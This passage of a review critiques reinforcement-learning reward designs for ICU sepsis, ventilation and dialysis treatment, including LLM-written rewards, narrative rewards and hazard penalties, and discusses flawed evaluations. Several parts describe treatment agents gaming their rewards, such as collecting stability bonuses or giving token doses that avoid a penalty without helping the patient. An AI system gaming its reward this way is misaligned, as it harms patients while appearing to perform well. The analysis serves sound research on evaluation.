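So a potential built on blood pressure or lactate cannot fix a flaw in a survival reward or in the records. In the earlier example, treatment A had a value of 60 and treatment B had a value of 100, based on only three survivors. If the patient's state has a potential of 50 and the stay ends after this decision, the values become 10 and 50. B's value is still 40 points higher, so the agent still chooses it. Confounding by indication also remains, because the added term lowers the value of treating and of not treating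 by the same amount.

The term may still make learning easier for a neural network trained on noisy samples, as subtracting the predicted outcome may have done in the stroke registry. If the potential predicts the patient's outcome well, the agent only has to learn the much smaller differences between treatments. The term would not help the AI Clinician, which worked from a transition table.

A designer who wants physiology to change the agent's objective therefore has to violate the proof's conditions. *medR* does this deliberately by leaving survival out of the reward and adding a penalty for treatment.

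### When the potential is the whole reward

Because there is no underlying survival reward and the final score is not set to zero, the agent's total is the discounted score of the last recorded state, minus the starting score and the treatment penalties. The agent receives a reward every hour, but its goal is determined at one moment, as with a survival reward. Here that moment is the patient's last recorded hour, and the total does not include whether the patient lived.

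The paper's sample reward for sepsis shows how this can go wrong. Its potential halves every 48 hours, on top of the discount factor of 0.99 per hour. Two patients might start in the same state. One dies at hour 24, with a last recorded score of 0.3 before the time decay. The other recovers and has a score of 0.8 at hour 72. After the decay and the discount, the final state is worth 0.17 for the patient who died and 0.14 for the survivor, whose extra 48 hours can only add penalties for treatment. The team reports a strong correlation between the reward and survival across past records, but this does not rule out such reversals.

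The penalties for treatment are large by comparison. Physiology makes up a third of the score in this sample, so over a 72-hour record the difference between the worst and best final condition is worth about 0.057 at the start. One hour at the lowest dose of either drug incurs a penalty of 0.0625. With a 24-hour record, the same difference would offset the penalty for about three hours at the lowest dose.

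The previous section described a patient whose blood pressure falls from 62 to 55 when the norepinephrine stops. Early in the stay, that fall lowers the score by about 0.013. The penalty for an hour of a middle-level vasopressor dose is 0.125, nearly ten times as much, so an agent free to maximize this reward would hardly ever treat anybody.

The sample may not be the reward behind the published results, because the printed code never defines one of its components and would not run. For sepsis, the team used batch-constrained Q-learning, which would also hide much of the problem because it rules out treatments that clinicians rarely chose in a given state. The resulting policies did give lower doses than those trained on hand-made rewards. The team presents this as restraint, but a reward that penalized treatment too heavily would have the same effect.

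One of the paper's proofs has a related problem. It is meant to show that the agent achieves the best physiology it can with a limited amount of treatment, but it adds up the rewards over an infinitely long stay. The factor γᵀ then shrinks to zero, which removes the patient's final condition from the sum. Only the starting score and the treatment costs remain, so the best policy is never to treat. The paper's other proof uses stays of finite length and gives the correct sum.

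Rewarding fresh measurements is also questionable. In the sample, a third of the score depends on how recently staff took each measurement. Suppose a patient improves, and staff cut the lactate and base-excess tests from every two hours to every 12. Just before the next tests are due, the potential is about 0.06 lower than under the old schedule, which equals the penalty for an hour of low-dose treatment. A sicker patient who is still tested every two hours doesn't lose those points. The agent doesn't order tests, but if staff test more often after starting a vasopressor, the reward for fresher data is credited to the drug. Riachi and colleagues' penalty on blood tests had the opposite sign, but both designs conflate the patient's condition with how closely staff monitor it.

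The same sum applies to Peng and colleagues' reward, where the potential is minus the log-odds of predicted death. Without a discount, a patient whose predicted risk falls from 40% to 5% earns a total of 2.54 however the risk changes in between, even if he dies the day after the record stops. For a given starting risk, the total depends only on the prediction in the last window, so any error in that prediction remains in the total while earlier errors along the way cancel.

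Peng and colleagues did not multiply the next state's potential by the discount factor, so holding a patient steady earns exactly zero. With a discount of 0.99, a one-unit fall in the log-odds is worth 1 in the first window and 0.88 in the fourteenth, so an early recovery earns more than a late one. The *medR* formula includes the discount factor, as the 1999 proof requires, and this removes the advantage of early recovery.

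### What the medR scores measure

The team trained policies on several rewards and scored them with weighted importance sampling (WIS). The survival-only reward gave +100 if the patient left intensive care alive and −100 if not. The hourly rewards used the SOFA score for sepsis, a published reward for ventilation, and an estimate of kidney function for dialysis. GPT-4 and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, each designed a set of *medR* rewards.

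| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival reward only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Hourly reward only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and hourly rewards combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| *medR*, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.4 | −18.4 | −39.5 |

The survival reward does badly in sepsis and ventilation, and the paper concludes that mortality is a poor training signal. But these scores don't measure mortality. The team scored all the policies on one additional reward, written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. It is sensible to use a shared measure and keep it out of training, but this one measures how well each policy meets criteria written by a language model. That puts a policy trained only to keep patients alive at a disadvantage, and it could come last even if it saved more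 lives than the others.

Even by this measure, the evidence that the new rewards are better than simpler ones is mixed. In sepsis, the plain SOFA reward scores within 0.8 points of the best result, and the confidence intervals overlap. In dialysis, the survival reward comes second, and its interval (−51.3 to −17.4) is almost the same as that of the GPT-4 reward (−52.7 to −16.5). The paper reports scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians'. These percentages mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and the same calculation puts the survival reward 60.1% above the clinicians in dialysis.

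The scores also have the usual weakness of WIS, which is that they depend mostly on the few patients whose treatment matched the policy. The team kept a tenth of the patients for testing policies, or about 750 in sepsis, 217 in ventilation and 86 in dialysis. In sepsis, the best policy chose the clinicians' combination of doses in only 26% of hours, so very few patients can have matched it for a whole stay. The paper doesn't report effective sample sizes.

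The team also measured how often each policy agreed with clinicians in patients who survived. In sepsis, agreement was 25.4% with the survival reward and 27.7% with the GPT-4 reward. The gap was larger in dialysis, at 50.8% and 66.4%, but results varied a lot between training runs. Agreement in dialysis was only 53.8% with the reward from the smaller model. Agreement with the treatment of survivors is weak evidence that a policy is good, since many of them would have lived under a range of treatments.

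*medR* also claims that an agent trained on a simple mix of survival and hourly rewards learns to hack the reward, collecting "stability bonuses" by keeping the patient safe without improving their condition. No one has observed this behavior. The evidence is that the mixed rewards correlated poorly with the team's measure of efficient improvement. The team calculated that correlation on the clinicians' own records, without a trained agent, so it shows that the reward fails to track efficiency as the team defines it but doesn't show what an agent would do.

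The paper calls the low WIS scores for ventilation and dialysis proof that mixed rewards lead agents to stall patients. But in dialysis, the mixed reward's score falls between those of the two *medR* rewards. A low score could also come from an agent that overdoses patients rather than stalling them. The claim doesn't fit every mixed reward, since Raghu and colleagues' reward includes a small penalty for an unchanged SOFA score. The team could have tested the claim by training an agent in a simulator and checking whether its patients stopped improving.

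### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues start from a different complaint. Survival puts a patient who walks home in the same category as one who leaves on permanent dialysis, and no formula for lactate will tell them apart. Doctors do describe the difference when they write the discharge summary. The team therefore had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and grade each stay from 1 to 5:

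- 1: died after a rapid and possibly avoidable collapse
- 2: died after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survived with severe lasting damage or close to death
- 4: survived with a partial recovery
- 5: survived with a good recovery

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. The model's grades therefore seem about as reliable as a clinician's, though agreement about a summary doesn't show that the summary is a fair account of the treatment.

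To turn the grades into a reward, the team trained a neural network that gives a number to every four-hour window, based on the patient's state and the treatment. They showed it pairs of stays with different grades. The network adds up its numbers for each stay, and a standard formula converts the difference between the totals into a probability that the first stay is the better one:

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

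Training pushes the better stay's total above the other's by a margin that grows with the difference in grade. Each pair also has a weight, equal to the difference in grade times the two relevance ratings. A pair graded 5 and 2, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. A pair graded 5 and 4 with the same ratings has a weight of 0.72.

The training data don't show which window made a stay good or bad, so the network has to infer this from patterns across thousands of stays, as an agent does with a survival reward. The resulting reward is dense, but it is learned from only one signal per patient.

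Before training an agent, the team squeezed each window's reward into the range from −1 to 1. This keeps the order of the windows but can change how stays rank by total reward. With a typical squeezing function (tanh, with no rescaling), a stay with rewards of 3, 0 and 0 drops from 3 to about 1.0, while one with 1, 1 and 0.9 drops from 2.9 to about 2.2. The agent would prefer the second stay, which the network had ranked lower. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

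### How survival gets back in

Doctors write discharge summaries knowing how the stay ended, and the grades depend on that outcome. Patients who died get a 1 or a 2, and patients who survived get at least a 3. Whenever the network compares a survivor with a patient who died, survival alone decides which stay is better.

These pairs also tend to have the largest differences in grade and so the largest weights. Suppose that 3% of patients have a grade of 1, 12% a grade of 2, 10% a grade of 3, 45% a grade of 4 and 30% a grade of 5. This split is invented, but the 15% share of deaths is real. If the team drew pairs at random and all summaries were equally relevant, pairs that match a patient who survived with one who died would carry 56% of the total weight.

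The finished reward tracks death very closely. Its total for a stay had a rank correlation with death of −0.57 in the Boston data and −0.69 in a separate set of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. Low death rates limit how strong this correlation can be, so even a reward that ranked every survivor above every patient who died, with few ties, would reach only about −0.62 in Boston and −0.72 in Amsterdam. The SOFA and lactate reward, which explicitly includes survival, had correlations of −0.63 and −0.72.

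By the same calculation, the narrative reward scores a random survivor higher than a random patient who died about 95% of the time in Boston and 98% in Amsterdam. On the same scale, the predictor of death that Liu and colleagues built reached 85%. The network received at most three days of measurements and treatments per patient, so it is hard to explain how it did so well. Doctors withdrawing treatment from dying patients might account for some of it, as might the length of the record. Tan and colleagues don't discuss this.

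Including survival in the reward is reasonable, since it is what patients most want, but the grade also reflects how ill the patient was on arrival. The model's instructions list organ failure on arrival and poor earlier health as signs of a 2, and they require an absolute grade of the outcome, with no adjustment for the patient's chances. The disability score in the stroke registry mixed treatment and prognosis in the same way.

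Here, treatment is also one of the network's inputs. The sickest patients get the most vasopressor and the worst grades, so the network can learn to penalize vasopressors. The finished reward did fall as doses rose for patients with a SOFA score below 5, and for those above 15 it was highest at moderate doses. The paper calls this clinically plausible, and it may be right, but confounding by indication would produce the same penalty on treatment in mild cases.

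*medR* had warned about hindsight two months earlier. Its team also tested a reward in which a language model read a patient's whole stay, including the outcome, and divided 15 points of credit or blame among the decisions. They rejected the approach partly because the model tended to invent credit or blame when given the outcome. Tan and colleagues spread the judgement over thousands of stays, which should average out some of the invented credit and blame. Averaging will not remove a pattern that all the summaries share, such as describing a death as inevitable when the patient arrived very ill.

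As a control, the team shuffled the grades between patients and trained the network again. The correlations with outcomes almost disappeared, so the original network had learned from the grades. The control can't show whether the network learned about treatment or prognosis, because shuffling removes both kinds of information.

### A test that favours light treatment

Tan and colleagues used the same conservative Q-learning method to train and compare policies based on the narrative reward, survival alone, SOFA with lactate, and the NEWS2 early-warning score. They measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones, then tested whether patients with larger differences did worse, adjusting for age, earlier illnesses and severity at the start. They did not estimate how patients would do under each policy.

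The table shows how much each outcome changes when the distance increases by one standard deviation. Support-free days are the days in the first week when a patient is alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

| Policy trained on | Log-odds of death | Support-free days | Hours until shock resolved | Fluid per window (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative reward | +0.48 | −0.84 | +7.8 | +61 |
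| Survival | +0.50 | −0.62 | +5.1 | +18 |
| SOFA and lactate | +0.50 | −0.64 | +5.4 | +17 |
| NEWS2 | +0.31 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32 |
| None (random doses) | −0.01 | +0.21 | −4.2 | +15 |

The narrative policy does about as well on mortality as the policies trained on the two rewards that include survival directly. It has the strongest associations with the other outcomes, and the ranking of the policies was broadly similar in Amsterdam. The team concludes that narratives capture both survival and the quality of recovery.

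The results for the random policy give a reason for doubt. The paper describes its associations as weak or inconsistent, but patients whose doctors deviated more from the random doses came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, with an interval far from zero. Harmful advice can't explain this association, because random doses contain no advice.

More likely, the distance partly measures how much treatment a patient received. Doses range from level 0 to level 4, so a random dose is on average 2 levels away from that of an untreated patient, but only 1.2 away from that of a patient who gets level 2. Untreated patients are therefore among the furthest from the random policy, and they tend to be the healthiest. In Amsterdam, the distance from random doses even predicted death, with a coefficient of 0.24, not much below the 0.31 for the NEWS2 policy.

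A policy that recommends little treatment for most patients gets the opposite result. The patients whose treatment differed most from its recommendations received a lot of fluid and vasopressor, and they were generally sicker. Adjusting for initial severity corrects for some of this, but not for patients who got worse later and then needed more treatment.

Treatment also counts as failure in two of the outcomes. A day on vasopressors can't be a support-free day, and the team counts a patient as in shock while any vasopressor is running, whatever the blood pressure. The link with fluid and vasopressor use is even closer to being true by definition.

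The comparison with NEWS2 also doesn't show much about dense rewards. Tan and colleagues argue that since NEWS2 is dense too, the narrative reward must owe its advantage to better information. But their NEWS2 reward is easy to beat because it can score an early death above survival. In every window the agent loses the patient's score divided by 20, and a death subtracts only 1 point at the end. The agent's total is about −3.9 for a patient with an average score of 5 who survives a full record of 18 windows, but about −2.5 for one with a score of 10 who dies in the fourth window.

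The team avoided off-policy evaluation because each policy had its own reward, which they say makes the values incomparable. That is true if each policy is scored on the reward it was trained on, but they could have scored every policy on hospital survival, as sepsis researchers often do, and reported the effective sample sizes. Within their own method, a policy of never treating would have been a more revealing control than random doses. Its distance from the clinicians' doses is the amount of treatment each patient received, so it would probably have scored very well.

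## Clinical hazards added to the AI Clinician's reward

Rewarding good care in every window requires researchers to agree on what good care is, but they can more easily agree on a few choices that are almost always bad. The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London and safety engineers at the University of York listed four such choices in sepsis treatment and penalised them, while keeping the reward for 90-day survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) report that the retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than clinicians. Most of the hazardous choices remained, and the paper includes no estimate of the effect on survival.

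### Four choices to avoid

The York group had developed a general method for assessing the safety of machine-learning systems. While applying it to the AI Clinician, York researcher Yan Jia noticed that no fixed rule stopped the program from making obviously dangerous decisions. Two of the developers describe this in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), comparing such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Clinicians on the team then defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

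| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Excess vasopressor | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor dose above 0.65 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Withheld fluid | Mean blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
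| Excess fluid | Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Across 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices, or 2.2%. (The counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more, possibly because hazards overlap or because of an addition error.) The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards, and on withheld fluid the difference was not statistically significant.

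Some of the "hazards" were probably sound decisions whose reasons nobody recorded. Doctors left dangerously low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and it is hard to believe that all of these decisions were mistakes. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The team also acknowledges that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. High pressure can be deliberate too, for example after some kinds of bleeding around the brain.

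The definitions also depend on when staff recorded each measurement. In the earlier example, blood pressure collapsed to 50 within a single window but averaged 67. If a program uses that average, leaving the patient untreated does not count as a hazard.

### What the penalty changed

The team subtracted 30 points wherever a clinician in the training records had made one of the hazardous choices. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. Under the AI Clinician's survival reward, 30 points are equal to a 15-percentage-point change in the probability of survival, ignoring the discount. The penalty is the same whether the untreated blood pressure is 54 or 35.

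The retrained policy made 18,929 hazardous choices, 1,150 (about 6%) fewer than the original AI Clinician. That is a surprisingly small reduction for such a heavy penalty. Part of it may not be due to the penalty, because the team retrained the policy with Q-learning, while the 2018 version used policy iteration.

One likely reason for the small effect is that the AI Clinician picks one treatment for each state, while the hazards depend on each patient's exact blood pressure. Suppose a tenth of the windows in some state have a pressure below 55. Without penalties, giving nothing has a value of 80 and a low dose of vasopressor has a value of 70. The penalty applies to only a tenth of the untreated windows, so it lowers the value of giving nothing by about 3 points, to 77. The agent still recommends giving nothing to everyone in that state, including the patients whose pressure is dangerously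 low.

A fixed rule that checked the patient's actual blood pressure before showing a recommendation could remove all the listed errors without changing the reward, but it would not provide an alternative dose. A penalty in the reward lets the agent choose the next-best treatment and account for the hazard in earlier decisions.

The team estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. They consider the drop from 99.5 to 90 slight, and expected it because the retrained policy's score includes the penalties. *Rewards and reprimands* also describes the retrained agent's performance as great "in terms of expected patient survival".

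These values cannot be used to estimate survival. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 0 for clinicians would mean that about half of the patients died, but only about a fifth of patients in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data died. Both quartiles for the original policy are 99.5, which again suggests that a few surviving patients received nearly all the weight.

The drop is also oddly small. If the team had about as many patients as in 2018, the retrained policy made roughly one hazardous choice per patient, which should have lowered the score by about 30 points before discounting, but it fell by only 9.5. Perhaps the patients with the most weight in the estimate were less ill and rarely came close to any of the hazards. Scoring both policies on survival alone would have separated the effect of the penalties from any change in deaths.

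### Penalising errors instead of rewarding targets

If a patient's treatment includes none of the four choices, the agent earns exactly the survival reward. It gains nothing by raising blood pressure from 60 to 75, so it has no incentive to overdose the patient to reach a target, whereas a dense reward for blood pressure might create one. The designers also need less medical knowledge, because doctors who disagree about whether to aim for 65 or 75 can still agree that a pressure of 45 usually needs treatment.

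The agent would still accept up to 15 extra deaths per hundred patients to avoid one certain penalty. It can also avoid a penalty without preventing the harm. For a patient with a blood pressure of 45, any dose of vasopressor avoids the penalty for untreated low pressure, even one too small to help.

The retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, and a low dose may be right for many of these patients. But a low dose is also the smallest change that avoids the penalty, which could also explain the increase, and the study has no patient outcomes that could distinguish between the two explanations.

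The penalties also do not discourage errors missing from the list. Festor and colleagues name one such error, giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. Others are hard to list in advance because nobody expects a program to make them.

### Recommendations that rest on six patients

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code to look for unexpected errors. They selected states where it recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and patients for whom it predicted a much better outcome than the real one. They then simulated these patients' stays under the learned policy and compared the simulations with the medical notes.

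One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had almost stopped giving her fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor dose of 0.13. Both amounts are below the limits that Festor and colleagues later set, so their penalties would not have prevented this recommendation.

Clinicians had given the recommended aggressive treatment to only six patients in that state, and all six survived. Of the 161 patients who received the most common treatment, almost no fluid and no vasopressor, 148 survived. If the aggressive treatment had the same 92% survival rate, there would still be a 60% chance of all six patients surviving. The records therefore give no good reason to prefer the aggressive treatment.

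In the 100 states where clinicians followed the policy least often, its recommendations were based on an average of 6.4 examples, compared with 154.5 for the usual treatment. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them. The AI Clinician's cut-off of five examples had allowed these treatments. The 100 states account for 26% of the training data, so the problem was not confined to unusual patients.

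Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. He survived in all five simulated stays, two of which lasted only four hours. Fluids and vasopressors can't cure lung cancer, so the predicted survival was not credible.

Ji and colleagues then checked how often the model's simulated patients left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would normally stop first. This happened in 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in survival, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the training records. They suspect two causes. A patient may receive the drug early in a four-hour window and be stable by the end of it. Each training record also ends after at most 20 windows with the patient's eventual outcome, so a patient who is still on treatment at that point seems to be suddenly discharged.

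That cut-off also made the model end stays too early. The AI Clinician's developers had defended their model by showing that simulated and real stays had nearly the same average length. Ji and colleagues point out that the averages can match even when the spread of lengths is quite different, as it was in their rebuilt model. None of these problems was apparent from the high scores in the 2018 paper.

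### Ventilator settings and copied habits

Inspection can also find faults in policies that pass several numerical tests. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings, using data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19. The models chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The reward combined short-term measures of breathing with final outcomes such as death and length of stay, and the team tried six weightings.

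The team derived two policies from each model, one unrestricted and one that could change each setting by only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation. The team then rescored these policies with the weightings they had not been trained on, and 44% failed. This second test is useful because a policy that does well only with one arbitrary weighting is a poor candidate for treating patients. But every test used the same patients, measurements and estimation method, so a policy that exploits a flaw in any of these could pass them all.

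One model that passed was among the top 10% by estimated value, yet it was biased against one combination of medium-to-high pressure and 80–100% oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues say this could rule it out for clinical use. An average over all patients can hide a bias that affects only one setting. Limiting changes to one level prevents erratic jumps, but the team acknowledges that it also prevents a large increase when a patient needs one.

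In sepsis, a similar check found a policy that seemed to copy how doctors treat dying patients. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, use "toxic mimicry" to mean copying habits that would harm other patients. Doctors often stop vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care. These patients tend to have high lactate, so a policy could learn to reduce treatment as lactate rises, when guidelines would call for more.

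The study compared two neural networks. The first predicts clinicians' doses from the patient's measurements and earlier treatments. The second uses conservative Q-learning (CQL) and is not given earlier treatments. The first network's predictions were much closer to the clinicians' doses, but the two had similar scores under fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), at 65.3 and 63.4.

The researchers then raised only the lactate values in the patients' records. The imitating network reduced its average treatment by about 15% before partly recovering at extreme lactate values, while the other network increased treatment by about 10%. The test combined fluids and vasopressors into one number, so it doesn't show which of the two the imitating network cut.

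Another test covered only vasopressors. The researchers lowered the blood pressure in the input, either by itself or together with a rise in heart rate and lactate. On MIMIC-IV data, the imitating network recommended less vasopressor when all three got worse than when only blood pressure did. This is better evidence of a dangerous policy, and the problem had not shown up in the FQE scores.

The evidence that comfort care caused the pattern is indirect. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* reports that clinicians' use of vasopressors fell quickly in the last ten hours before death, which fits the explanation. But Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, so they could not retrain the network without those patients. The lactate test also created unusual records by pairing very high lactate with treatments that doctors had chosen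 for a lower level. An imitating network may handle such records badly even if it has learned nothing from dying patients. Both dose tests used only one training run per network.

If Ren and Liao are right, a better reward would not have helped, because the imitating network was trained only to match doctors' doses. Hiding earlier treatments may cause other problems. When Lu and colleagues hid them, their agent recommended a vasopressor in every window. Such an agent could still pass the lactate test if its doses rose with lactate, because the test checks only the direction of the change, not whether the dose is sensible.

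### A model of the circulation

Researchers can also add knowledge of physiology to the patient's state. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* does this with a simple model of the heart and arteries, in which

mean blood pressure = blood pumped per beat × heart rate × resistance of the vessels / 60

A program given only blood pressure and heart rate can't distinguish between some patients who may need different treatments. For example, two patients might both have a heart rate of 90 and a mean pressure of 60, but one pumps 70 ml per beat against a resistance of 0.57, while the other pumps 35 ml against a resistance of 1.14. The first patient's blood vessels are too wide, so a vasopressor may help. The second patient's heart pumps too little blood, perhaps because the circulation needs more fluid.

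The team trained a neural network to estimate these hidden quantities from the patient's history. The model's fixed equations have to reproduce the measured heart rate and blood pressures from those estimates. The agent then receives the estimates along with the usual measurements.

The equations can't tell the two patients apart either. If the blood pumped per beat and the elasticity of the arteries are both halved and the resistance is doubled, the equations give the same mean, upper and lower pressures. The data determine only combinations, such as blood per beat times resistance, which anyone can calculate from mean pressure and heart rate. The researchers acknowledge that some quantities can't be identified but argue that the combinations are still useful. The network did reproduce the measurements fairly well when a quarter of its inputs were missing.

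The resulting agents recommended vasopressors more often as blood pressure fell, a relationship that Jeter and colleagues said their rebuilt AI Clinician had failed to learn. Retraining the agents with another algorithm and a different way of sampling the data gave similar results. These checks kept the circulation model in place, so they don't show whether it caused the agents to learn this relationship.

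The reward still included changes in the SOFA score and a final reward for survival. A better description of the patient could reduce confounding if it captures how ill the patient is, but changing the reward cannot. Even a better description cannot show the outcomes of treatments that nobody tried. The researchers do not claim that their policy would save more lives than doctors do.

### Tests with doctors and patients

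*From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. The AI Clinician's developers have planned two studies in working intensive-care units, but neither tests whether the software saves lives. The first, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, aimed to check that the software runs reliably. Off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations for patients whose identities were hidden, so the advice could not affect treatment.

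The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the program in real time at the bedside in four units. A registry copy from February 2026 lists the study as not yet enrolling, with 64 participants planned, including doctors and patients. It is a feasibility study in preparation for a large randomised trial. It excludes patients who are not receiving full treatment and those whom doctors expect to die within 24 hours. These exclusions make sense for safety, but the study would therefore provide little evidence about how the program treats dying patients.

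Researchers have also tested how doctors respond to such advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluids and vasopressors. A separate randomised experiment, listed for the same November 2026 conference session as Ren and Liao's paper, gave written cases to 228 critical care physicians. Their decisions moved towards the AI's advice but did not change significantly in quality, so a doctor's review is not a complete safeguard against a bad policy.

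The largest recent study of a learned rule concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors can add to norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on other patients' records, including 10,217 from 227 outside hospitals. In the outside records, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

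This is an association in old records, and the adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The reward included blood pressure and norepinephrine dose as well as mortality. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine. If the reward favours lower norepinephrine doses, giving vasopressin could increase the reward through both measures without preventing any deaths.

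Two trials are testing earlier vasopressin on patients, but with simpler rules. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists a trial of 2,050 patients that compares a lower and a higher threshold for starting the drug. It began in February 2024, a year before the learned rule was published, and should finish in December 2027. Cleveland Clinic's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot, with 300 planned patients, that randomises them to early or standard treatment based on their norepinephrine dose. If starting earlier saves lives, that would support giving vasopressin earlier, as the learned rule generally recommends, but it would not show that the rule's recommendations for individual patients are better than a fixed threshold.
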